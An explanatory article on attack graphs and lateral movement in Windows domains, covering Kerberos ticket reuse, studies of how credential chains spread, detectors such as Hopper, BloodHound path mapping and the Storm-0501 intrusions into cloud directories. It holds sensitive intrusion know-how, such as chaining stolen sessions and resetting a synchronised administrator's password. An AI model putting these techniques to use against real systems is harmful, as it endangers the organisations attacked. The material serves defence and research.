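# Lateral movement and attack graphs: how a small grant of system access can compound

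## Accounts, credentials and reachable access

Organisations control access to their computer systems by assigning rights to accounts. For example, an administrator may allow one account to open the payroll folder and another to install software on a certain machine. The rights explicitly assigned to an account are its direct grant. They are easy to list, but they often understate what the account's holder could end up controlling. Suppose an account has full control of a machine that a colleague has logged in to. The account's holder may then be able to use the colleague's access, which may include control of further machines. The reach of a starting point is everything that a person or program can control by following such steps from it, however many steps it takes.

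Intruders exploit the difference between the access an account is granted and the access it can be used to reach. The first account or machine they gain is their foothold, and moving from there to others inside the system is lateral movement. *Total Identity Compromise* (matthewzorich, 2023), from Microsoft's incident response team, reported that in most of the team's cases involving a central account directory, attackers had taken complete control of it, often starting from an ordinary user's account. Incident responders see the serious cases, so this tells us little about how often a small intrusion grows, but it does show that an intruder can start with an ordinary account and gain control of the whole directory.

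Security practitioners draw an attack graph to find out in advance what access is within reach. Its nodes are accounts, machines, groups or conditions, and its links show what control of one node makes possible next. The graph can also include an AI agent, since an agent too starts with an account and some permissions.

### Logins and the rights that come with them

An account is the record a system uses to recognise a person or program and look up what they may do. To use the account, its holder presents a credential, which here means anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or login ticket. Formal definitions are narrower. The *credential* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes an object or data structure that binds an identity to a card or token in its owner's possession. NHIMG, a trade site on software identities, draws a distinction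 that matters more for reach. It treats the credential as proof material, separate from the identity, so an organisation can replace the credential or let it expire while the identity stays the same. The separation also creates a risk, because a system that accepts a credential will usually treat whoever presents it as the rightful owner.

A login session starts when the system accepts the credential and lasts until the user logs out. During the session, the machine keeps something that stands in for the password so that the user doesn't have to type it for every file. *Heat-ray*, by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, describes how this works in Kerberos, a widely used login service. The user gives her machine a secret once. The machine exchanges it for a ticket that entitles the machine to act on her behalf, and stores that ticket. When she opens a file on another computer, her machine uses the stored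 ticket to obtain a second one, which is good for that computer only. The stored ticket is more valuable because the machine can use it to obtain any number of these narrower tickets. The paper adds that this is not a defect in Kerberos. Modern identity services typically trust a computer to make requests for the person logged in, so an attacker who takes over the computer can make those requests too.

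Someone with administrator rights on a machine can change anything on it and read what it stores, including data kept for other people's sessions. Microsoft's *Attractive Accounts for Credential Theft* warns that someone with the highest level of access to a computer can extract the credentials of other accounts logged in there. An administrator therefore has, in effect, power over everyone who logs in to the machine, although no list of permissions shows this.

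Administrators usually assign rights to groups of accounts rather than to individual accounts, and every member of a group can use the group's rights. This saves a great deal of work, but adding a person to a group gives them every right the group has now or acquires later.

Many organisations keep all these records in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, groups and machines in a Windows network, called a domain. Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* describes a store of information about the objects on a network, including users' names and passwords. Servers called domain controllers hold this store. According to Microsoft's *Securing Domain Controllers Against Attack*, a malicious user with privileged access to one of them can alter or destroy the directory and, by extension, every system and account that Active Directory manages. A domain controller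 is therefore a natural target in an example, as is a domain administrator, an account with control over the whole domain.

MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, covers the ways intruders enter and control remote systems on a network. MITRE notes that they can do this with legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, which may make them harder to notice. Privilege escalation means gaining stronger rights than one started with. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* lists local administrator rights and an ordinary account with administrator-like access among its examples. Many real steps involve both, but intruders who go from one clerk's account to another's have moved laterally without escalating, and those who become administrator of the machine they already use have only escalated.

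All of this applies to programs as well as people, and AI agents are a recent case. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out through tools, such as functions for reading files, querying a database, running other programs or sending messages. The model receives the result of each action and chooses the next. The tools operate on systems that require an identity, so the agent needs its own account or the use of someone else's, with a credential and enough permissions for its task. An agent's account has a direct grant and a reach like any other. Reach depends only on permissions and logins, so whether a given agent can carry out the steps and whether it tends to try each require separate evidence.

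### Nodes, links and paths

In the simple form of the attack graph, a link is an arrow from one node to another, and it means that whoever controls the start can control the end. Dunagan and colleagues use this definition with four kinds of link:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in there;
- from an account to a group it belongs to;
- from an account to a machine it administers;
- from a group to a machine its members administer.

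When a user logs in to a machine, the link in the graph runs from the machine to the user, because the machine holds the user's session and so gives control over the user's account. This link is easy to draw backwards because people speak of the user logging in to the machine. Other permissions also create links. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, lists the right to reset another user's password, the right to add members to a group, and several others.

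An attack path from a foothold *s* to a target *t* is a sequence *s* → *v*₁ → *v*₂ → … → *t* in which every arrow is a link in the graph. The reach of *s*, written *R*(*s*), is the set of all other nodes to which such a path leads. A search for these nodes starts with a set containing only *s*. Each round adds every node that a node already in the set links to, and the search ends when a round adds nothing new. Each round before the last adds at least one node, so in a network of *n* nodes the set stops growing after at most *n* − 1 rounds.

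Checking machines or permissions one by one will miss how small grants of access can compound. Swiler and Phillips (1998) made this objection to the scanning tools of their day in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. The tools worked through a "laundry list" of weak settings on each machine and gave an administrator a set of items to fix, but they could not identify a sequence of steps that would together do more harm than any one alone.

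A link in the graph indicates that control is possible, but it can be wrong. Firewall rules or network segmentation will sometimes block a step that the permissions allow. Dunagan and colleagues accept this, but they think it unsafe to rely on such barriers in most cases, because administrator rights open so many ways into a machine. The simple graph therefore overstates reach where a barrier holds, and it also understates reach where its data are missing a login or a permission.

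### An example network

The rest of this discussion uses an example network with seven nodes: three accounts (Ana, Omar and Dana), a group (Helpdesk), Ana's desktop computer (DESK), a file server (FILES) and the domain controller (DC). Eight links connect them, and each exists for an everyday reason.

| Link | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana → DESK | administrator | Ana installs her own software |
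| DESK → Ana | login | Ana works at this machine |
| DESK → Omar | login | Omar logged in to repair a fault |
| Omar → Helpdesk | member | Omar is a support technician |
| Helpdesk → DESK | administrator | The help desk maintains the desktops |
| Helpdesk → FILES | administrator | The help desk also maintains the file server |
| FILES → Dana | login | Dana logged in to do maintenance |
| Dana → DC | administrator | Dana runs the domain controller |

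Ana's direct grant contains one machine, DESK. As its administrator she can control what it holds, and it holds Omar's session, so she can act as Omar. Omar is a member of Helpdesk, which puts the group's rights at her disposal. Among them is the administration of FILES, where Dana has a session. Acting as Dana, Ana controls DC. The attack path is

Ana → DESK → Omar → Helpdesk → FILES → Dana → DC.

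The path has six links and passes through every other node in the network, so *R*(Ana) has six members, although Ana directly administers only one machine. The step to Omar is both lateral movement and privilege escalation, because his group administers a server and she does not. The step to Dana raises Ana's rights much further.

The two links outside the path, DESK → Ana and Helpdesk → DESK, lead back to nodes that Ana already controls, so they add nothing to her reach. They matter for other starting points. An intruder who starts by breaking into the desktop computer also gets Ana's account through DESK → Ana. Every member of the help desk can reach Ana's computer through Helpdesk → DESK, and her account from there.

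The table deliberately omits the links from DC to every other node. These links exist because control of DC brings control of the whole domain, but including them would clutter the example without changing Ana's count of six.

Ana can take control of the domain controller, although nobody decided that she should. Someone let her manage her own computer, someone else gave the help desk access to the file server, and Omar and Dana logged in to the machines they needed for their work. Dunagan and colleagues trace the danger in large organisations to this kind of accumulation, in which each grant is reasonable locally but the combined access is unacceptable. Reviewing each person's permissions separately would miss the problem, because Ana's list has a single entry and nothing in Dana's points to Ana.

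The login links are also the least stable part of the graph. Ngo points out that sign-ins change it rapidly, whereas Omar's membership of Helpdesk may last for years. If Dana's session on FILES has ended and the server has kept nothing from it, the path stops at FILES until she logs in again. An intruder, or an agent that starts at Ana's node because it works with her credential, could follow the whole path only while both sessions were available. If only the first was available, it would have to wait for the second.

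Real directories are far larger. *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, a guide published by the Australian Signals Directorate in September 2024, describes directories with thousands of objects that have complex permissions and relationships between them. The Directorate warns that organisations often overlook the relationships that give an intruder complete control. Paths like Ana's appear to be common. Ngo cites a 2025 report by Atkinson in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the accounts and machines that control the directory. That figure describes only the surveyed networks, and it counts possible routes rather than completed intrusions.

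### Origins

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a given user or program can ever acquire a particular right. They proved the problem undecidable in its most general form, as O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* (1994) turned one class of such problems into a search for a path through a directed graph, and in 1998 Swiler and Phillips proposed generating attack graphs automatically from a network's configuration and a list of known attack steps. Dunagan and colleagues applied the idea in 2009 to the logins and administrator rights of a large organisation. John Lambert of Microsoft remarked, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs"; Robbins's *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* dates the remark to April 2015. In August 2016 Robbins and two colleagues released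 BloodHound, a free tool that maps attack paths in Active Directory. The abstract of their DEF CON talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), contrasts it with the slow manual routine of gathering credentials, examining each new machine and starting again. The first version had only three types of node and link, as its creators recall in SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*. By August 2025, SpecterOps (2025) reported, the tool also covered Microsoft's cloud identity service and the paths between it and an organisation's own domain.

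## How one compromised machine leads to many

Ana's path to the domain controller in the example network repeats one move. An intruder who controls a machine takes over an account that has logged in there, then uses that account's rights to get into another machine, where someone else has logged in. Dunagan and colleagues named this repetition the identity snowball. The intruder doesn't need to find a new software flaw on every machine.

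The first internet worm reused identities from the machines it captured, and a partly automated attack spread across several institutions in a similar way in 2004. In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues still knew of no identity snowball inside a large enterprise's internal network, but SpecterOps (2025) has since described one. Intruders known as Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials and moved laterally until they had a domain administrator's rights. They then crossed into the cloud identity service, helped by weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise it with the organisation's own directory. SpecterOps sells software that maps such paths, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

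### What each ticket permits

In Kerberos, the stored ticket that lets a machine act for its user is the ticket-granting ticket. The narrower ticket for a single computer is a service ticket. An identity snowball uses them as follows:

1. The intruder takes control of a machine and uses the ticket-granting ticket of a user who is logged in there, or who logs in later, to request service tickets.
2. The service tickets give access to other computers where the user has rights. Where the user is an administrator, the intruder can take control of the whole computer.
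3. The newly captured computers may hold other users' ticket-granting tickets, or may receive them when more people log in. The intruder repeats the process with each new identity.

Whether an attack can spread from a compromised machine depends on which ticket the machine receives. If Dana changes a setting on the file server from her own computer, the server receives only a service ticket, which cryptography prevents it from using to pose as her elsewhere. If she logs in to the server to make the same change, it stores her ticket-granting ticket, which can be used to pose as her wherever she has rights. Only logging in creates the link FILES → Dana.

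According to Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Windows keeps Kerberos tickets on a machine only while the user is logged in. By default the tickets expire after ten hours, though a machine can renew a ticket-granting ticket for a week. NTLM, another Windows login method, leaves a scrambled form of the password that often stays on the machine after the user logs out, until someone restarts the machine. This scrambled form remains usable until the user changes the password.

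### Reach in one large organisation

Dunagan and colleagues measured how far a snowball attack could spread in an unnamed organisation. The organisation's systems supplied 8.5 days of data from March 2007: a record of the Kerberos tickets granted, a scan of who administered each machine, and network logs for matching the two. The resulting graph had 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 links.

| Part of the graph | Number |
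|---|---|
| Machines | 197,631 |
| Accounts | 91,563 |
| Groups | 62,725 |
| Links from a machine to an account that logged in there | 130,796 |
| Links from an account to a machine it administers | 309,182 |
| Links from a group to a machine its members administer | 380,320 |
| Links from an account to a group it belongs to | 3,695,878 |

Logins make up only about 3% of the links, while group memberships make up more than four-fifths. But logins are the only links that start at a machine, so every path that continues beyond a machine has to include a login.

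The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where at least one user had logged in during the period, and followed the links from each. An intruder starting on any one of 981 of these machines could reach more than 1,000 others. The paper omits counts above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the typical reach could have been a little over 1,000 machines or most of the organisation. The researchers wanted to find links worth removing, and these figures describe the network before any removal.

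The sample left out machines without a login, which have no outgoing links in this graph and therefore no reach. The logins formed 130,796 distinct pairs of machine and account, so at most 130,796 machines had a login and at least 66,835, about a third, had none. Machines with a reach above 1,000 were therefore at most about 65% of all machines. That is a serious exposure, but it does not support the paper's claim that an intruder could start from almost any machine. On a machine without a login, the intruder would first have to wait for someone to log in.

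The main analysis also discards the time of each login, so a link such as FILES → Dana stays in the graph after Dana has logged out. Dunagan and colleagues chose this as a worst case, reasoning that people tend to log in to the same machines again, so an intruder who misses one session can catch the next.

They then tested the opposite assumption, that every ticket vanishes immediately after login, on 100 randomly chosen machines. The intruder could now take over an account only if they already controlled the machine when the account's owner logged in. The median starting machine still led to more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, so old logins cannot explain the large reach. However, the calculation assumes that the intruder acts at the moment of every login and that every step succeeds, which is more plausible for an automated program than for a person at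 a keyboard.

A more basic limit is that all of this data comes from one organisation, nearly two decades ago. Dunagan and colleagues explain that such data are hard to obtain because they would show an attacker how to attack the organisation. They expected many other organisations to be similarly vulnerable, since granting extra rights is often the easy way to do administrative work on Windows, but they had no second data set to check this.

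### Why reach grows so fast

Reach grows through branching. Suppose that control of one machine gives control of *b* new machines on average. If *b* is below 1, the spread soon dies out. If it is above 1, each round tends to capture more machines than the round before, and after *k* rounds the expected total, including the first machine, is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵏ = (*b*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1).

The counts in the table allow a rough estimate of *b*. Dividing logins by machines gives 130,796 / 197,631 ≈ 0.66 logged-in accounts per machine. Dividing direct administrator links by accounts gives 309,182 / 91,563 ≈ 3.4 machines per account. Together,

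*b* ≈ 0.66 × 3.4 ≈ 2.2.

At that rate the total passes 1,000 machines in the eighth round.

The estimate is rough, mainly because people often administer the machine they log in to. Ana's right to administer her own desktop would count towards the average of 3.4, but it gives an intruder who starts there no new machine. If every account administered the machine where it logged in, each would give access to only 2.4 other machines on average, and *b* would fall to about 1.6, which is still enough for growth.

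Multiplying two averages also hides how unevenly logins and rights are spread. In a network of 198 machines and 100 accounts, 99 clerks might each log in to and administer a single machine of their own, while one support account logs in to and administers the other 99. There is one login per machine and about two administered machines per account, so the same calculation gives a *b* of about 2. But an attacker on a clerk's machine can't reach any others this way, while an attacker on any of the support machines can reach the other 98.

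The organisation's graph was uneven in much the same way. About 30,000 accounts each logged in to only one machine, while a few logged in to a great many. Administrator rights and group sizes had a similar distribution. The danger is greatest when a node has many links on both sides. On some machines, groups with thousands of members had administrator rights, so an attacker who controlled any one member's account could take over the machine. A few automated tasks also used a highly privileged account to log in to many machines. If such an account administers every machine it logs in to, it leaves a ticket on each one that gives access to all the others.

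The estimate leaves out rights held through groups, so the true figure is higher, but averages don't show by how much. Only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups administered any machines, so most memberships in these groups gave no administrative access. It would therefore be misleading to multiply the average account's roughly 40 memberships by the roughly six machines the average group administered and conclude that each account could administer about 240 machines.

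*The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) models an intruder who steals credentials on one system, uses them to enter the next, and repeats this through local administrator rights. The systems that spread the intrusion best were often unremarkable on their own, but their connections to one another gave wide access across the network.

Hagberg and colleagues connect the threshold at 1 to a theorem about random graphs. Let each of *n* users log in to *d* computers chosen at random from *m*. An intruder who gains a user's account through one computer can go on to *d* − 1 others, and each of those has about *dn*/*m* other users. The branching number, counted here in accounts, is therefore

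*d*(*d* − 1)*n* / *m*.

When the formula gives a value below 1, even the largest connected part of a big graph stays tiny, but above 1, one part includes a substantial share of all the nodes. With 1,000 users and 10,000 computers, the value is 0.6 when each user logs in to three computers and 2 when each logs in to five. In the researchers' simulation, going from three computers per user to five increased the largest connected part from almost nothing to about 4,000 nodes. Small differences in how many computers people use can therefore determine whether an intruder is confined to a small part of the network.

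### Login graphs elsewhere

Later studies mostly build their graphs from records of who logged in to which machine, which are easier to obtain than a full list of permissions. A link in such a graph means that someone logged in to a machine, but the login may not have given them control of it. The graph also leaves out permissions that nobody used during the period the records cover.

Hagberg and colleagues published nine months of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 708 million events, 11,362 users and 22,284 computers. On one working day, 8,272 users logged in to 9,857 computers, an average of 4.8 computers per user. The formula gives a branching number of about 15 for that day, far above the threshold. This figure is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that users choose computers at random, and real users don't. About 9,000 of the computers had one user that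 day, and a few had more than 1,000. The data also count access across the network as a login on both computers, although a computer that receives only a Kerberos service ticket can't reuse it elsewhere.

*D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) compares networks by running the same simulated intruders on three graphs of 30 days of logins, two from Microsoft and one from Los Alamos. The researchers gave each machine one of four levels of credential, from ordinary user to domain administrator, and repeated the simulation with plentiful, moderate and scarce administrator credentials. The intruder started on a machine at the lowest level and could enter a neighbouring machine if that machine's level was at most one above the highest the intruder had already collected. An attempt succeeded if the intruder reached the domain controller.

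| Network | Machines | Links | Success, plentiful | Success, moderate | Success, scarce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, small | 100 | 279 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Microsoft, large | 2,039 | 3,853 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Los Alamos | 14,813 | 223,399 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.976 |

Under the same rules, the intruder almost always succeeded in the Los Alamos network and failed 199 times out of 200 in another. Freitas and colleagues attribute the success at Los Alamos to the network's dense connections, which also seem to have made the supply of administrator credentials irrelevant there. But they had no record of the real credentials, so they placed them at random, and they assumed that the most central machine was the domain controller. Their figures show how much a network's shape can matter, but they are not estimates of how often real intruders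 succeed.

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) uses 15 months of data from Dropbox, a cloud storage company that deliberately kept employees' access narrow. The data cover 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. The login graph was sparse. More than 90% of machines received logins from at most ten others and made logins to at most ten, because most people log in directly to the server they need.

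Even with such narrow access, an intruder at Dropbox could usually reach a high-value server, such as a domain controller. The researchers simulated attacks from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees, assuming that an intruder on a machine could use the credentials of anyone who had recently logged in there. They could construct a path to a high-value server from 40 of the 50 machines. Only 13 had a path made up entirely of logins that legitimate users had made before. From the other 27, an intruder would have had to make at least one new and therefore unusual login.

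### Telling lateral movement from ordinary logins

An intruder in an identity snowball uses valid credentials, so a defender has to find the few malicious logins among a very large number of legitimate ones. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) defines the task as building a function *s*(*u*, *r*, *v*; *t*) that gives a high score when a link of type *r* from *u* to *v* is anomalous in the graph at time *t*.

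But ordinary work also produces unexpected links. On-call staff maintain machines they rarely touch, and new employees have no login history. At Dropbox, alerting on every login along a link with no recent history would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month, even after Ho and colleagues filtered out routine traffic.

An intruder who moves laterally to a machine that the first victim couldn't access has to switch to another person's credential. The detector Hopper therefore searches for a chain of logins in which the credential changes and the chain reaches a machine new to the person who started the chain.

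Suppose an intruder on Ana's desktop uses Omar's credential to log in to the file server. The log shows a login from Ana's machine under Omar's name, so the switch in credentials is clear. Hopper raises an alert if Ana hasn't accessed the file server recently, which the researchers defined as within the past 30 days.

Other cases are ambiguous. An intruder on Omar's own laptop could log in to the file server as Omar, then log in to the domain controller as Dana. If Dana had also logged in to the file server during the previous 24 hours, the login to the domain controller might be her own. Hopper then scores the chain by how rarely people have used the links on either side of the possible switch from Omar's account to Dana's, and by how often past chains have connected the same two endpoints. It raises alerts only for the highest-scoring chains, within a daily budget that the security team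 sets.

The Dropbox data included one exercise by the company's red team, specialists who imitate intruders, but no known real attack. Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated attacks. Hopper flagged at least one login in 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier detector that flags unusual logins produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number. Of the 18 attacks that Hopper missed, nine were missed because the logs had wrong details about a machine, such as its owner. In the other nine, every login followed a link that the credential's rightful owner had used on at least three earlier days.

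Nine false alarms a day added up to 3,560 over the 13-month test, or 0.12% of the logins examined. However, the researchers had simulated every attack in the data except the red team's. The method also depends on the intruder needing a second credential. In an organisation where many employees already have broad rights, an intruder may not need to switch credentials, and Ho and colleagues think such an organisation would gain more from tightening permissions than from any detector.

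Newer detectors are hard to rank. Many researchers test theirs on a later release from Los Alamos, which covers 58 days and about 1.65 billion events, with traces of a red team's attacks, according to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026). In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) compared how six detectors had used these data and found that each had been scored on a different portion. Some tests had removed accounts that the red team never captured, which eliminates potential false alarms, but a defender couldn't do this without already knowing which accounts were safe. When Larroche retested three widely cited methods under common rules, the results differed significantly from the published ones. *CyberGFM* (2026) reports higher precision than the previous best detectors, but that claim is hard to judge until the competing detectors are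 tested on the same events with the same labels.

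## How attack-path tools map a Windows domain

BloodHound and similar tools combine logins with permissions that login records leave out, so an administrator can see an attack path before anyone has taken it. A collector program gathers data from the directory and from machines across the network. The tool turns the data into a graph of nodes and links, which the user searches for paths to the accounts and machines that control the whole domain, such as domain administrators and domain controllers. Practitioners call these targets Tier Zero.

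### What the collector can read

SpecterOps' *SharpHound Data Collection and Permissions*, which documents BloodHound's Windows collector, states that any account in the domain can by default read almost all the directory data the tool uses. This includes group memberships and the lists of who may change which account, group or machine. Access to the directory can't be limited to administrators because people and programs use it all day to look up colleagues, printers and group members.

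Each Windows machine keeps its own list of local administrators and its own record of who is logged in, so the collector has to query individual machines as well as the directory. In his October 2017 talk *BloodHound*, Robbins said that any domain user could collect this information too. Microsoft's updates have closed much of that access. From Windows 10 version 1607 and Windows Server 2016 onwards, only a machine's administrators can retrieve its list of administrators by default, and reading its logins now takes similar rights. Compass Security's *BloodHound Inner Workings Part 1* (2022) noted that the updates had made collection harder than it was a couple of years before.

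An intruder with a clerk's account may therefore see less of the map than a defender can. But to get the fuller map, the defender must give the collector strong rights on every machine, and an account with administrator rights everywhere is a valuable target. SpecterOps recommends narrower rights where Windows allows them, but knows of no alternative to full administrator rights for collecting the list of what each user may do on a particular machine.

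### Links that pass control on

BloodHound's path searches follow a link only if control of its start gives enough control of its end to use the links that lead on from there. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* lists more than 50 such kinds of link for Active Directory, compared with three in the first version. These are the main groups:

| Kind of link | Why control passes on | In the example network |
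|---|---|---|
| Group membership | Every member can use the group's rights | Omar → Helpdesk |
| Administrator rights | An administrator can change or read anything on the machine | Helpdesk → FILES |
| Active session | The machine holds something that stands in for the user's password | FILES → Dana |
| Control over another object's settings | The holder can change the settings to gain use of the object | None |

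Control over settings covers a wide range of permissions. In SpecterOps' example, any member of the service desk can reset Bob's password without knowing the current one, then log in as Bob. Someone with permission to add members to a group can add themselves. Someone who can edit an object's list of permissions effectively has full control of the object, because they can grant themselves any rights they lack.

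Some of these permissions are obscure. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server. ESXi servers that belonged to a domain gave administrator rights to any domain group with a particular name, whoever had created the group. In several real networks, SpecterOps found paths to this group from Authenticated Users, a built-in group that covers everyone with a working account. ESXi servers often host domain controllers, so thousands of ordinary users could have had a route to control of the domain. VMware has fixed the flaw in a newer version.

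Other permissions matter only in combination. For example, an account with two separate rights to read changes in the directory can obtain the stored password data of every user. BloodHound leaves the individual rights out of its path searches and adds one combined link when the same account has both.

### Assigned permissions, exposure and impact

SpecterOps uses the term access graph for a map of assigned permissions. It links people to groups and groups to resources, and auditors use it to check that everyone has only the access they should. This check works as long as everyone acts under their own identity. An attack graph also includes the ways someone who controls a machine or an account's settings can act as another person.

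Without its three login links, the example network is an access graph in which Ana can reach only DESK, and only Dana can reach the domain controller. Adding the login links changes nobody's assigned permissions, but it increases the number of nodes Ana can reach from one to six, and the number that can reach the domain controller from one to six.

Two counts summarise a node's position in an attack graph. Its exposure is the number of other nodes that can reach it, and its impact is the number of other nodes it can reach. In the notation used earlier, where *R*(*v*) is the reach of *v*,

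exposure(*t*) = the number of nodes *v* ≠ *t* for which *t* is in *R*(*v*),

impact(*s*) = the number of nodes in *R*(*s*).

Following the arrows backwards from FILES shows which nodes can reach it. Helpdesk administers FILES, Omar belongs to Helpdesk, DESK holds Omar's session and Ana administers DESK, so the exposure of FILES is 4. Following the arrows forwards leads to Dana and then DC, so its impact is 2.

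SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines both measures as counts of principals, which are things that can log in and hold permissions, such as users and computers. This definition excludes the group Helpdesk, so the exposure of FILES falls to 3 of the network's 6 principals, or 50%, while its impact stays at 2.

These figures depend on omitting the links from DC to everything else. With those links included, Dana and DC can also reach FILES, and FILES can reach the whole network. Every node then has an exposure of 6 and an impact of 6, so the counts are the same for a critical server and a clerk's desktop. A more useful measure is the share of accounts with any path to Tier Zero, which Ngo puts at about 70% of users. A SpecterOps product datasheet (2025) gives much the same number as an average across domains, so it is best treated as a vendor's figure.

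Counts of paths are harder to interpret. Techzine (2026) reports SpecterOps's claim that fixing a single critical weakness blocks more than 17,000 attack paths on average. Suppose 170 accounts each administer the same 100 machines, and a technician who administers the domain controller is logged in to all 100. The accounts then have 170 × 100 = 17,000 paths to the domain controller. Removing the technician's rights on the domain controller blocks all 17,000 paths, but these start from only 170 accounts. Logging the technician out of one machine blocks 170 paths, but every account can still reach the domain controller through the other 99 machines.

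### Finding the shortest path

Like the search for reach, a search for a path to a domain administrator works outward from the foothold, but it also records which link first led to each new node. When it reaches the target, it follows those records back to the start. Because it covers every node one link away before any node two links away, the first path it finds has the fewest links possible.

Suppose the help desk in the example network can also reset Dana's password, which adds the link Helpdesk → Dana. Ana now has a path to the domain controller with five links:

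Ana → DESK → Omar → Helpdesk → Dana → DC.

The search returns this path instead of the six-link path through the file server. An intruder might still prefer the longer path, because Dana would notice that her password had stopped working but might not notice someone using her existing session on FILES. The count also gives every link the same weight, even though an intruder has to act to take over a server but doesn't have to do anything for Omar to be a member of Helpdesk.

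The number of links in a path is still a reasonable first guide to its difficulty. Counting them doesn't require estimating how hard each one is, and each extra step usually gives the intruder another chance to fail or be noticed. Robbins claimed in 2017 that attack graphs had cut a process from two and a half weeks to an hour for his team of professional intruders. That is a developer's estimate of his own tool's value, but much of the older process was working out by hand who had access to what, which a search does quickly once the data are available.

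### Storm-0501's route to the cloud

Storm-0501, the group whose identity snowball SpecterOps described, got from a single server to control of its victims' cloud systems. Microsoft's *Storm-0501*, published in September 2024, combines observations from several intrusions, so no one victim necessarily experienced every step:

1. The group gained a foothold on a server that was open to the internet, using stolen credentials or known flaws that the owner had not repaired. Poor security practices at the victim also gave it administrator rights there.
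2. With those rights it obtained credentials for other machines, where it found more credentials, and it repeated this across a large number of devices.
3. The credentials eventually included those of a domain administrator, which gave it access to a domain controller.
4. It then took over the server that synchronises accounts between Active Directory and Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service. The server stored credentials that could be used to change the cloud passwords of synchronised accounts.
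5. In some cases, a captured domain administrator also had a cloud account with the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful in Entra ID, and no second login check protected it.

Control of the cloud directory let the group create a lasting way to sign in as almost any user. In some intrusions, the group also encrypted the victim's machines and demanded a ransom.

A later intrusion shows why the shortest path may not be the easiest. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large enterprise whose subsidiaries had separate Active Directory domains and several cloud directories. At the start of the account, the intruders already had domain administrator rights. They tried to sign in directly as several privileged cloud users, apparently with valid credentials, but a required second login check and other access rules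 stopped them.

The intruders then crossed into another of the company's domains and took over a second synchronisation server, which served a different cloud directory. There they found an automated account that was a Global Administrator and had no second login check registered. They used their control of the domain to change the account's password, which the synchronisation service copied to the cloud. They could then register their own second check.

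The cloud directory accepted the account only from a machine registered in both the directory and the Windows domain, so the intruders moved between machines until they found one that qualified. They then copied the company's data and deleted much of it, although protections against deletion saved some of the storage.

The group mapped the victim's cloud permissions with AzureHound, a collector in the BloodHound family, so the intruders had the same kind of map as defenders. SpecterOps' *Applying Attack Path Management to Identity Security* argues that conventional permission-management tools could not have prevented the lateral movement, because they cover only explicitly assigned rights. Microsoft's description of the attack supports a weaker conclusion. Login controls blocked the direct route, and the intruders succeeded where the victim had not applied them to a powerful account. Microsoft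 also stresses that most of the victim's domains lacked Microsoft's monitoring software, so, like SpecterOps, it has a commercial interest in its diagnosis.

### Beyond Active Directory

Storm-0501 needed a path through two identity systems, and many organisations have more than two. An employee may log in through Okta, a single sign-on service that gives access to many applications with one login, to open GitHub, where the company keeps its code. Automated processes may then run that code with rights in AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. A map of only one of these systems doesn't show how access to it can lead to access in the others.

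SpecterOps (2025) announced BloodHound 8.0 in July of that year, with OpenGraph, a framework for importing data from other systems. In March 2026, the company added Okta, GitHub and Jamf (a service for managing Apple computers) to its commercial version. In April, SpecterOps' *BloodHound 9.0* (2026) introduced a standard way to collect data from such platforms and let users define their own types of node and link. In July, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had added AWS and Microsoft's identities for AI agents to the commercial version's graph.

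The new links follow the same reasoning as those in a Windows domain. SpecterOps' *GH_AdminTo* defines a link from a GitHub role to a repository, which stores a project's code. The role gives its holder full control of the repository's settings and lets them bypass most of the rules that protect its code, unless the organisation has applied those rules to administrators. If an automated process runs the code under a powerful cloud identity, control of the repository may also lead to control of that identity.

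SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) reports that, during early testing at one client, any employee whose account came through Okta could have taken over critical GitHub repositories and highly privileged AWS roles used for building and releasing software. The company doesn't name the client, and it describes a path its tool found, not an intrusion. The example suggests how an ordinary employee's login can lead to access to systems that different teams administer.

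The July release also lets customers connect their own AI agents to BloodHound's findings, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). The stated purpose is to help security teams decide what to repair first. The connected agents can therefore read a list of the organisation's weakest points.

### False paths and missing paths

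Login links are hard to collect in full. BloodHound's older documentation estimates that one scan of the network may find only 5 to 15% of the sessions that exist, and it recommends scanning several times. The effect on a path with two login links is severe. If a scan has a 15% chance of finding each session, it has only about a 2% chance of finding both DESK → Omar and FILES → Dana, assuming that the two are independent. After ten independent scans, the chance of having found a session that is always there is

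1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%,

and the chance of having found both is about 65%.

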